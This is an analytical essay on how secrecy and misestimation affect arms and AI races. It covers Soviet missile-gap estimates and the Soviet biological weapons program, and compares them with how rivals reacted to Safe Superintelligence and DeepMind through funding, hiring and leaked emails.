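*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, collects most of the later estimates. The last ones come from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a declassified intelligence estimate. The main figures are from the majority of agencies, except those from August 1960, which are the CIA's because the agencies could not agree.

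| Date of estimate | Launchers in 1961, main estimate | Launchers in 1961, Air Force | Launchers in mid-1963, main estimate | Launchers in mid-1963, Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Between 50 and 200 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 50 | 75–125 | 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

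The analysts understood the missile quite well. In 1959 an expert panel got its weight and the size of its warhead about right. The panel also noticed that the Soviets had held only 15 tests in a period when it had expected 20 to 30, and correctly concluded that this was not a crash program. The analysts' big mistake was to assume, because the tests continued, that the Soviets would deploy the missile widely. The missile used a fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long, and it needed an enormous amount of support equipment. Around 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model.

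In the spring of 1960, an American working group reviewed about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and could confirm only the test range. One CIA analyst estimated that a force of 500 missiles would have required up to 500,000 construction workers, and he and his colleagues were baffled that there was no trace of them. The Air Force thought American spying had missed the evidence. As late as June 1961, the official estimate left open whether the Soviets had hidden their missiles well or had built very few.

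Only much better coverage could settle how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had. U-2 flights had photographed the test range but not most of the possible missile sites, and Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months for diplomatic reasons. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected ICBM sites. That August, the first successful Corona satellite returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. By September the Americans had good coverage of more than half the likely deployment areas and cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

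### Boasting behind a curtain

Soviet exaggeration, as well as secrecy, contributed to the American mistake. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. The CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June. According to the Arms Control Association, when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that the important thing was "that Americans believed in our power." He could check whether they did, because a spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs had access to the intelligence estimates.

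The boasts were believable because the Soviets had visibly succeeded in space and nobody could inspect their factories. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a talking paper, blames the crisis chiefly on the impression those successes made, and says the agency's estimates contributed to it but did not cause it. If the Soviets had hidden their missiles and said nothing, the Americans might have worried much less.

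Secrecy also can't explain why people who faced the same secrecy disagreed. British intelligence had much the same raw information as the Americans and estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately, though it did poorly on shorter-range missiles. The U.S. Air Force, which would have received much of the money for a larger American force, consistently gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. We can't tell how far any of the services skewed their estimates on purpose.

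The political scientist Robert Jervis offers an explanation that doesn't require dishonesty. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argues that people fit new evidence to what they already believe, and tend to see an adversary's actions as more planned and coordinated than they are. In an example from Kaplan, nearly everyone thought the Soviet aim was a disarming first strike. A dozen missiles were too few for that, so CIA analysts at first hesitated to report that the Soviets might have only a dozen, and said 40 or 50 instead.

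The bias sometimes ran the other way. Albert Wohlstetter's *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) found that most American forecasts of Soviet missile forces in the 1960s were too low. People who have just been embarrassed by a false alarm may well overcorrect.

### Whether better information slowed the buildup

The Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to fund or accelerate about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. If fear of a missile gap had been the main reason for these programs, the September 1961 estimate should have led to large cuts.

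Within days of that estimate, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara drafted his recommendations for the next six years. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* contains them, along with the Air Force's and Navy's requests.

| American missiles | Mid-1961 | McNamara's plan for mid-1967 | Air Force and Navy requests for mid-1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman ICBMs | 0 | 1,000 | 2,600 |
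| Polaris submarine missiles | 80 | 656 | 720 |
| All ICBMs and Polaris missiles | 122 | 1,887 | 3,569 |

McNamara also rejected a request for 52 more B-52s, and his plan cost about $10 billion less over five years than the military's. But he still planned to increase the number of missiles fifteenfold at a time when the Soviets had four launchers. His main argument against the larger force was that the extra missiles would destroy few additional targets, which he could have argued without satellite photographs.

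The new information had so little effect partly because it concerned the present. Minuteman missiles took more than two years to build, so McNamara had to guess how many missiles the Soviets would have in the mid-1960s, and he thought the Soviets might not have decided that yet. His target list for 1965 included 200 to 500 protected Soviet missile sites, although he had no evidence that the Soviets were protecting any. He also wanted to match the Soviets in mid-1964 even if they had the roughly 850 missiles that the Air Force forecast.

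By 1967 the United States had exactly the 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris launchers it had planned in 1961. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara defended planning for a "worst plausible case". He also conceded that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known Soviet plans more accurately. That supports the view that secrecy sped up the buildup, but he was judging his own decisions in hindsight, and in 1961 he had other reasons for them, including pressure from the military and Congress.

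The U-2 photographs of 1956 had a clearer effect than the later Corona photographs because they arrived while the government was still deciding whether to buy more bombers. By the time the Corona photographs arrived, the factories, budgets and campaign promises for the new missiles already existed.

### A biological program that grew when its rival quit

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, according to Restricted Data's *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012), a blog post about Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the program. The Soviets got some help from two American books published in the 1940s by Theodor Rosebury, who had run a laboratory in the American wartime program, according to slides on the same history from CISSM (2013), a security research center at the University of Maryland.

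In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, banned developing or possessing them. But the United States and the Soviet Union had removed a British proposal for on-site inspections, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. At the end of 1971, while diplomats were finishing the text, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that the program included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories working under civilian cover.

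The Soviet Union may have expanded its biological weapons program because it thought the United States was lying about having ended its own. American intelligence had encouraged that belief in the late 1960s with a deception operation that falsely implied the United States had a clandestine program. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) raises the possibility that the deception backfired. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, call it "a horrendous mistake". They think it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, and that this belief helped drive the Soviet program.

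The operation can't have started a program that was already forty years old, and the Soviets had other reasons to expand it. The senior scientists and the General Staff directorate who would run the program wanted the expansion. The lack of inspections doesn't show what the leaders believed either. A government that sincerely suspected the Americans would have wanted to inspect their laboratories, but not if it had to open its own in return.

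The best evidence that Soviet officials sincerely believed in a hidden American program comes from people below the top leadership. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet program who defected in 1992, recalls in Alibek and Handelman's *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed this until he toured American facilities in December 1991 and found no such program. He says his superiors still wanted a report accusing the Americans. If his account is accurate, he had sincerely believed the claim, but his superiors were by then using it as a convenient pretext. However, Alibek was explaining his own past, and the views of officials in 1991 are weak evidence of what leaders believed when they approved the expansion twenty years earlier.

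Documents might settle the question, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned more from interviews with former Soviet scientists than from declassified records. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal papers in which Soviet leaders debated how to cover up the program. The papers show that the leaders knew they had something to hide, but not why their predecessors had wanted the program. Belief in a hidden American program probably made the expansion easier to justify, but the expansion would probably have happened anyway.

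Soviet secrecy had a very different effect on the West, which did not learn the full scale of the program until the defections of 1989 and 1992. The United States had suspicions but did not resume making biological weapons. One of the largest secret weapons programs in history failed to start a race, mainly because its rivals did not know how large it was. The program was still dangerous, and in 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) traced the outbreak to a release from a military facility.

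### When hiding and showing pay

Khrushchev wanted his rivals to overestimate the Soviet missile force, while the managers of the biological weapons program wanted to hide it completely. Two theories help explain the difference.

In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström model a weak state that may or may not have dangerous weapons and can refuse inspections. To use invented numbers, suppose a strong state gains 4 by attacking an unarmed country and loses 6 by attacking an armed one. It should attack only if it thinks the chance that the country is armed is below 40%. If half of all weak states are armed and none of them allows inspections, the strong state attacks nobody, and the unarmed half are safe without paying for weapons. Inspections would expose them and give them a reason to arm, so ambiguity can reduce the spread of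 weapons.

Khrushchev had a similar motive. Historians who have read Soviet records say he feared the Americans would exploit his weakness if they discovered it. The strong state in this example can only attack or hold back, but the United States could also build more missiles. Even if the bluff helped deter an attack, it may have left the Soviet Union further behind.

Brendan Green and Austin Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), study states that have a real military secret. Revealing it may deter a rival but also helps the rival find a countermeasure. A state has more reason to reveal a capability if the rival would struggle to counter it, or if the state has other ways to do the same job. Khrushchev's imaginary missiles easily fit this theory because he had no military advantage to lose by talking about them. The Soviet biological program had little deterrent value because announcing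 it would have meant admitting a treaty violation.

The Americans faced the same choice about their spying. They could have calmed the public by releasing their photographs, but the Soviets would then have learned what the cameras could see. According to the National Park Service, Richard Nixon declined to rebut the missile-gap claims during the 1960 presidential campaign for this reason. A government that knows the truth about a secretive rival can't easily use it in a public argument if it has to keep its source secret.

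### Secrets that alarmed nobody

Because historians rarely study secret programs that alarmed nobody, the known cases can be badly unrepresentative. If 10 of 100 secret programs alarmed a rival, and historians knew about all 10 but only 5 of the other 90, then two thirds of the known programs would have alarmed a rival, compared with one tenth of all programs.

Cryptography offers an example of secret work that rivals didn't know about. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ told only a small circle of officials. American academics published the same idea in 1976 and an equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977, and GCHQ didn't reveal that it had been first until 1997. Because the academics didn't know they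 had a rival, they neither hurried to beat GCHQ nor gave up because it was ahead. The secrecy affected them only by keeping the method from them for about four years.

IBM kept a similar secret at the request of the American government. By 1974 its researchers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers. The secrecy again delayed outsiders without alarming them, and outside researchers rediscovered the method more than a decade later.

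Outsiders did not know that the Soviet biological weapons program was a threat, just as they did not know about the inventions under wartime secrecy orders. A well-funded AI lab is closer to the Soviet missile program, which everyone knew existed. But a lab doesn't need to bluff to prevent an attack, and its competitors have no equivalent of the Corona satellites to correct their estimates. McNamara's surplus missiles also had no civilian use, whereas a company that builds too many data centers because of a rumor can still sell the computing power, which makes it less expensive to take the rumor seriously.

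## Safe Superintelligence, 2024 to 2026

Nobody outside Safe Superintelligence (SSI) can yet compare its progress with what its rivals believed about it, as historians can now do for the Soviet missiles of 1961. The public record shows what SSI promised, who funded it, and some of how its competitors responded. Nearly all of this concerns spending and hiring, and almost none concerns safety at rival labs.

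### What SSI promised

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy announced the company on 19 June 2024, a month after Sutskever left OpenAI. On a one-page website, Safe Superintelligence described itself as a "straight-shot" lab with one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. It meant to improve its systems "as fast as possible" while keeping its safety work ahead. Freedom from product cycles and short-term commercial pressure would let it "scale in peace". Sutskever explained that he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

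Competitors could see SSI as harmless, because it wasn't going to take any of their customers for years, or as a threat, because it was trying to build the industry's most valuable product as fast as it could. SSI's promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms develop only as fast as safety research allows. Rivals couldn't tell whether SSI was keeping the promise, because it published no measure of its capabilities or its safety work.

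### Three funding rounds

| Date | New money | Reported valuation | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | 10 |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Not reported |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, reported but unconfirmed | Not disclosed | About 50 |

According to figures in ITPro's *OpenAI's former chief scientist just raised $1bn for a new firm*, the first round valued SSI at $500 million per employee. The valuation rose more than sixfold over the next seven months, though SSI had published nothing in the meantime and had reportedly shown its investors very little.

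Even the total SSI has raised is uncertain. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), a page by a forecasting company, warns that online profiles give totals of $3 billion, $6 billion, $7 billion and an invented $14.1 billion. One automatically generated page also lists made-up revenue. The three rounds add up to $8 billion, $1 billion more than Globes reported, but this includes $5 billion from Nvidia, a figure Verdict attributes to Bloomberg. Verdict notes that Nvidia didn't disclose the amount.

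### Whether to release nothing until the end

By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure that SSI should go straight to superintelligence. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether that was still the plan, he answered "Maybe." He said the plan would spare SSI the "rat race" that companies with products have to join, which forces difficult trade-offs on them. But he also thought that people can't grasp what powerful AI is like from essays and need to see it working, and that superintelligence might take too long for SSI to wait. Even if SSI went straight to superintelligence, he said, it would still release it gradually, so the question was what to release first.

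Sutskever told Patel that he now cared more about showing AI to the world early, and that this might change SSI's plans. He predicted that AI companies would become much more paranoid about safety once their systems felt powerful. If he is right, a lab that keeps a powerful system secret prevents its rivals from seeing something that would make them more careful.

Patel asked whether a successful release would show competitors how to copy it. Sutskever thought it wouldn't, but he expected them to learn "that something different is possible, and that is information." If he is right, SSI's silence would slow down any competitor that doubts a better method exists, as in Choi's model of research races.

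His other remarks gave competitors little reason to hurry. He said SSI was investigating whether some ideas were promising, and that it had made "quite good progress" over the past year. He expected an AI that learns as well as a person, and then surpasses people, in 5 to 20 years.

### Nvidia gets a look inside

Eight months later, SSI said it needed a much bigger computer. On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and access to its Vera Rubin systems, which would raise the lab's computing power tenfold. NVIDIA said it made the deal after getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research.

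Nvidia's investment is the best outside evidence that SSI has something valuable, but Nvidia also had a commercial motive. SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, and the deal helps Nvidia compete with Google as a chip supplier. Globes expected SSI to repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors.

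Suppose SSI spends $4 billion of the $5 billion on systems that cost Nvidia $1.5 billion to make. Nvidia has then put only $2.5 billion at risk for its share of SSI, so a competitor should treat the deal as a smaller bet on SSI's research than $5 billion. But if Nvidia could have sold the same systems to someone else at the same price, it is risking the full $5 billion.

Some coverage made the research sound more advanced than the announcement did. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that, according to Nvidia, SSI had reached significant research milestones. The announcement mentions only a new research direction and Sutskever's remark that the research was "worthy of scaling up", with no reference to milestones. A competitor who relied on the coverage would have formed a higher opinion of SSI than one who read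 the announcement.

The tenfold increase is also hard to interpret because neither company disclosed the starting point. FutureSearch estimates that SSI will have about 0.29 gigawatts of computing power in 2028, the second most among the six young labs it follows. SSI expected to have the extra computing power within a year, so it will probably be a more serious competitor in the second half of 2027 than it was when the rumors about its first model began.

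### The August rumors

In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, the SSI investor, said on a podcast that the lab planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, posted that he had just got access to a new model and that its release would be the most important of the year. He didn't name the model or its developer. Later that day the AI commentator Andrew Curran passed on what he called an unverified rumor that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, which means building AI that keeps learning after its initial training.

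The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), concluded that these clues pointed to Sutskever. By the next evening, Globes had reported that SSI had apparently found a way for a model to update itself while reading a document. It also reported a claim that SSI had already launched the model secretly and that people close to Sutskever were testing it.

Of these three sources, only Baker named SSI. Casado's firm also backs other companies, and his post could have described any impressive unreleased model. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, called a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). There is no evidence that Casado had tried this model. But people who took his post and Curran's rumor as confirmation of Baker's claim assumed that all three men meant the same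 lab.

SSI had launched nothing by the end of August. FutureSearch wrote in November that SSI had still shipped no model, product or paper, and no report of a release had appeared by early December.

FutureSearch's forecasts are the closest thing to a dated record of an outsider's beliefs about SSI. In August it put the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 at 38%, and by November it had cut this to 8%. Some of that drop reflects how little of the year was left. FutureSearch considers it most likely that SSI will show nothing through 2028, and puts the chance of this at 42% on one page and 38% in *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026).

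Both pages treat Sutskever's remarks to Patel as a reason to expect some release eventually, but the first wrongly dates them to July 2026 instead of November 2025. His softer position therefore looks new around the time of the Nvidia deal, although by then he had held it for at least eight months without releasing anything.

FutureSearch also calls SSI the most credible challenger to the leading labs among the young AI companies it covers, although SSI has the least to show. But FutureSearch doesn't expect SSI to match the leaders' models until around April 2031, so an outsider can evidently be very impressed by SSI without believing it is ahead. The rumors were wrong about the launch date, but nobody outside SSI knows whether they were also wrong about the technology, so we can't say that people who believed them overestimated SSI's progress.

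### What rivals did about money and staff

OpenAI reacted to SSI before SSI had made any progress that could threaten it. Hu, Tong and Cai reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had asked investors in its $6.6 billion funding round not to back five companies it saw as close competitors (*OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*). Clark confirmed that SSI was on the list, citing two people with direct knowledge (*Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?*).

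SSI was less than four months old and had about ten employees, so it must have been on the list because of its founders and the money it could raise. The other companies on the list, Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity and Glean, all had products that OpenAI could try. OpenAI was therefore treating SSI much as it treated competitors whose progress it could see. The request wasn't legally binding, and SSI raised $2 billion six months later.

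OpenAI also offered staff money not to leave for SSI. Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, xAI vie for superstar AI talent* reported in 2025 that it had offered $2 million each, plus $20 million or more in equity, to a few top researchers who were interested in SSI. That is roughly two years' pay for a top researcher. If five accepted, keeping them cost OpenAI at least $110 million. This counts as racing under the broad definition, which includes spending, but it wouldn't have made OpenAI's research faster than it would have been without SSI. OpenAI also paid bonuses of at least $1 million to researchers with offers from ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI voices, so a competitor doesn't have to be secretive to drive up pay.

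Meta went further and tried to buy SSI. Techzine's *Meta snatches SSI CEO after failed takeover and OpenAI staff*, citing CNBC, says that Sutskever refused and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then set out to hire Gross, who was running SSI. Sutskever told Patel that Meta made its offer while SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation, that he turned it down, and that Gross "in some sense said yes". However, *Meta held talks to buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, and Safe Superintelligence* cites anonymous sources who said that the talks never reached a formal offer. The accounts may differ only on what counts as an offer.

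We can't infer much from Meta's interest about how advanced it thought SSI was. According to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, Meta's latest language model, Llama 4, had been received coolly, and the company was looking for talent in many places. It invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive. It also discussed buying Perplexity, whose search engine anyone can use, so fear of hidden progress can't explain all the deals it pursued. Meta does seem to have been trying to speed up, but mainly because the model it had released disappointed people.

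### What Gross's departure told competitors

Gross had seen SSI's research from the inside, so his decision to leave may have been more informative than anything an investor had said. Patel asked Sutskever why a cofounder would leave if the lab was making breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that Gross had gained a lot of cash by leaving, and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta.

Suppose a cofounder would leave for such an offer 20% of the time if the lab had a breakthrough and 40% of the time if it didn't. A competitor who had put the chance of a breakthrough at 20% should have lowered it to 11% after he left. If the offer was so large that he would probably have left even if the lab had a breakthrough, the competitor should hardly have changed that estimate. Departures are common in the industry. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that four cofounders left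 another young lab, Thinking Machines, within a year, and that Google lost two prominent researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic in a single month.

### Google's unusual position

The competition for chips is less straightforward because Google, one of SSI's rivals, also supplied its chips, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned part of SSI. If SSI rented the chips through Google's cloud service, Google would have had a fair idea of how much computing SSI was using, while OpenAI and Anthropic could only guess.

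The move to Nvidia probably took some of that knowledge away from Google. It also put SSI in the queue for the same hardware OpenAI is using. If Nvidia can't make enough Vera Rubin systems for everyone, SSI's order would delay another customer's and slow rivals down, whatever they believed about SSI's research. There is no report of such a delay.

### No rival on record as changing its pace

As far as is known, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have not publicly said that they worked faster, cut safety testing or relaxed because of SSI. The timing of a release can wrongly suggest a reaction. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra days after the August rumors, but a company can't train a model in a week, so the rumors could at most have affected the release date. There is no evidence that they did.

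A company would have little reason to announce that it was worried about SSI, and even less to announce that it had stopped worrying. But OpenAI's request to investors and its retention bonuses both became public even though the company declined to comment on them. A large change of plans because of SSI would also have had a fair chance of leaking, since it would have involved many people and people in the industry often change employers.

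Suppose a crash program aimed at SSI would have had a 60% chance of leaking by now. Someone who originally thought there was a 10% chance of such a program should lower that to about 4%. A slight increase in urgency would be much less likely to leak. If the chance of a leak were only 5%, someone who thought the increase as likely as not should still put it at 49%. The lack of evidence therefore makes a large reaction to SSI less likely but barely changes the odds of a small one.

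When a company kept to its plans, we can't tell whether it carefully judged SSI to be no threat or never thought about it. The leading labs had each other's products to respond to throughout this period, and those may have mattered more to them than a company with 50 employees and no model.

### Whether SSI can scale in peace

Sutskever's case for having no products is partly about money. He told Patel that competitors with far more funding spend much of it on running their models for customers and on engineers and salespeople, so their advantage in research funding is smaller than it looks. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, a commentary on the conversation, finds some merit in this and adds that investors can't judge a company by its revenue if it has none.

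Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. If SSI had spread that over three years, it would have had at most a fifth of OpenAI's experimental budget each year. Sutskever answered that OpenAI had to divide its computing power among many more projects. He also argued that testing a new idea takes far less computing power than building the best possible system.

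SSI's isolation from commercial pressure has limits. A lab with no income has to keep persuading investors, and Globes reported that some of SSI's were pressing it to show progress toward a product by August 2026. SSI also needs more and more chips, and its new supplier profits when SSI expands quickly. These pressures were probably weaker in SSI's first two years, when a small team was testing ideas, than they will be once it is using a very large computer.

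Critics of SSI's founding objected that people who leave one AI company to start a safer one add another competitor to the race. SSI's own statements give this objection some support, since the company promised to go as fast as possible, and Sutskever told Patel that he saw the lab as an attempt to be "a voice and a participant". SSI's freedom from product cycles doesn't reduce the pressure on OpenAI or Google, though it might spare SSI some.

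The objection is strongest if SSI mainly took money and researchers that other labs would have had, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. OpenAI's behavior suggests that SSI competed for the same people and investors. It is less clear whether Nvidia would otherwise have spent its $5 billion on another AI company or on something else.

SSI adds less to the race if it is years behind, as FutureSearch thinks, than if its new approach is about to work. Adding a competitor would also be easier to defend if SSI were much more careful than the companies it might beat. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* doubts that it is, and describes Sutskever's approach to safety as little more than releasing AI gradually and dealing with problems as they appear. Sutskever named a goal, AI that cares about sentient life, and wanted some limit on the power of the strongest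 systems, though he said he didn't know how to set one. SSI may have a much better plan than he described, but it has given its competitors no evidence of such a plan that might persuade them to slow down.

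## How AI labs have reacted to hidden work and to released products

OpenAI and Google may never reveal what they privately thought of SSI, but a lawsuit has shown what OpenAI's founders thought of DeepMind, an earlier rival. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, later sued the company, and the case made public years of emails about DeepMind. Most of them are about money, staff and speed. The evidence about safety comes mainly from Google's response to ChatGPT and from the events of 2026.

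### DeepMind before and after its sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. When Google bought it in January 2014, the news site Re/code called it "secretive" (quoted in Payne, 2014, *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*). Business Insider ran the headline *What You Need To Know About The Stealth Startup*. DeepMind had no product on the market, but a month before the sale its researchers had published a paper on a program that taught itself to play Atari games.

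The clearest reaction to DeepMind in its quiet years was Google's decision to buy it, for a reported $400 million to $500 million (Kopytoff, 2014). Re/code's sources said that Google's chief executive, Larry Page, led the deal himself and that Google largely wanted the staff. A serious buyer can ask to see the research before paying, so Google had less need than anyone else to guess what DeepMind was working on.

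DeepMind published far more after the sale. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, listed DeepMind's Atari program, its speech generator WaveNet and its chess program AlphaZero among the field's main breakthroughs. So DeepMind was only partly secretive in the years when OpenAI feared it most, since rivals could read its results but couldn't see its unfinished work.

### What OpenAI's founders were afraid of

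The emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and the later trial exhibits in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* mention several fears.

| Date | Writer | What worried him | What he proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Sam Altman | Google might build powerful AI first | A new lab |
| November 2015 | Musk | Google's and Facebook's spending | Announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million |
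| February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind's talent, resources and progress | Higher pay and more urgency |
| January 2018 | Musk | A chart of conference papers, with Google far ahead | "Immediate and dramatic action" |
| December 2018 | Musk | An article about AlphaZero, and work he thought DeepMind wasn't showing | Billions of dollars a year |

Altman's email of May 2015, which led to the founding of OpenAI, doesn't mention hidden progress. He thought that someone was going to build powerful AI and that it would be good if this were "someone other than Google". In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his concern that DeepMind's Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that they worried Musk might too. In the safety models, this is enmity, and it doesn't depend on overestimating the rival's progress.

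Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has given the same account of the founding. According to Windows Central, he says OpenAI's founding "torpedoed" a plan to use Google's lead to work on safeguards. If so, fear of who would control AI left Google with less room to be careful. But Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years after it was founded, and a company that expects to use its lead for safety may not do so.

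Musk worried more about DeepMind's progress. In February 2016 he guessed that the chance of its "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, which he thought reasonable "given their resources". He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". He was planning for the worst case, but he didn't consider the consequences of being wrong. He wanted OpenAI to pay whatever it took to hire the best people and to achieve something significant in six to nine months.

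Some of his evidence was public, since DeepMind had published a paper three weeks earlier on AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. Sutskever, who had left Google a few months before, was calmer and replied that nobody could build such an AI yet because the key ideas were missing.

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading conference, with 83 from Google and 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. Within an hour Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure". Brockman answered that paper counts were a poor way to judge OpenAI because it didn't encourage its staff to write papers. The exchange suggests that a lab that publishes a lot can alarm a rival, even on weak evidence.

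The December 2018 email is the only one of the five that plainly expresses fear of hidden work. Musk linked to an article about DeepMind's AlphaZero and wrote, "And they are doing a lot more than this." He saw no chance that OpenAI would matter without a dramatic change. A few days later, he told its leaders that they should "always overestimate competitors" and were doing the opposite.

By then, however, Musk had left OpenAI's board. He had warned in January that his involvement would drop to near zero unless things changed. The founder who thought most highly of DeepMind had therefore largely given up on the lab meant to compete with it, much like the discouraged followers in the patent-race models. But he had other reasons to leave. OpenAI (2024) says he had demanded majority ownership and full control and been refused. He also thought Tesla, which he ran, was the only company that could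 hope to compete with Google, so he may have shifted his effort there more than reduced it.

The founders who stayed were less pessimistic than Musk, and they planned to grow from about 100 people at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years after Musk had put its chances at zero. He had underestimated OpenAI, but we can't tell from this whether he had also overestimated what DeepMind was hiding.

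### Other reasons to hurry

A lab can speed up because its own results show that something works, even if it has learned nothing about its rivals. Some of OpenAI's urgency came from such results. On 11 August 2017 its program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event". In April 2018, according to Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and kept Musk informed, another sharp improvement made people inside the lab worry that AGI was closer than they had thought.

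People who fear a rival may also try to slow it down instead of working faster. In February 2018 Zilis urged Musk to find a way to slow Hassabis down, and called this the only clearly good action she could see. Musk doubted he could, and suggested discussing it by phone.

That phone call shows how incomplete the emails are. Many passages are blacked out, and both sides chose documents to help them win a lawsuit. OpenAI published some of the emails in a post arguing that Musk had wanted it to become a for-profit company. The emails are still better evidence of motives than later interviews, because the writers didn't know how the race would turn out.

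DeepMind seems to have reacted to OpenAI before OpenAI had any results. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at the new lab a massive counteroffer. Brockman later wrote that OpenAI raised each founding employee's pay by $100,000 the next day. As in OpenAI's later response to SSI, the two labs were competing for people whose abilities they both already knew.

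The competition also gave OpenAI a reason to become more secretive. Karpathy warned in 2018 that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google, publishing would only help Google, which could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. In 2016, Sutskever had written that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being because it attracted recruits.

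In April 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. A secretive lab could reach that point without OpenAI knowing, and OpenAI would then keep competing with it.

### Microsoft looks more closely

Microsoft's concern about Google and OpenAI grew as it learned more about their work. In 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates about what the two companies were doing. *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) recounts that Scott had been "highly dismissive" of their earlier work, apparently including DeepMind's on Go. He began to take their work more seriously when they used their computing systems to build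 language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. When he examined the gaps between Google and Microsoft, he became "very, very worried".

Scott estimated that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to the chief financial officer, adding that this was why he wanted to "do this". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year. Much of the email is blacked out, and Nadella may have favored the investment already, so we can't tell how much difference Scott's alarm made. But Scott became alarmed because he had better information, and he might have stayed dismissive for longer if Google had hidden its language models and computing systems.

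### After ChatGPT and R1

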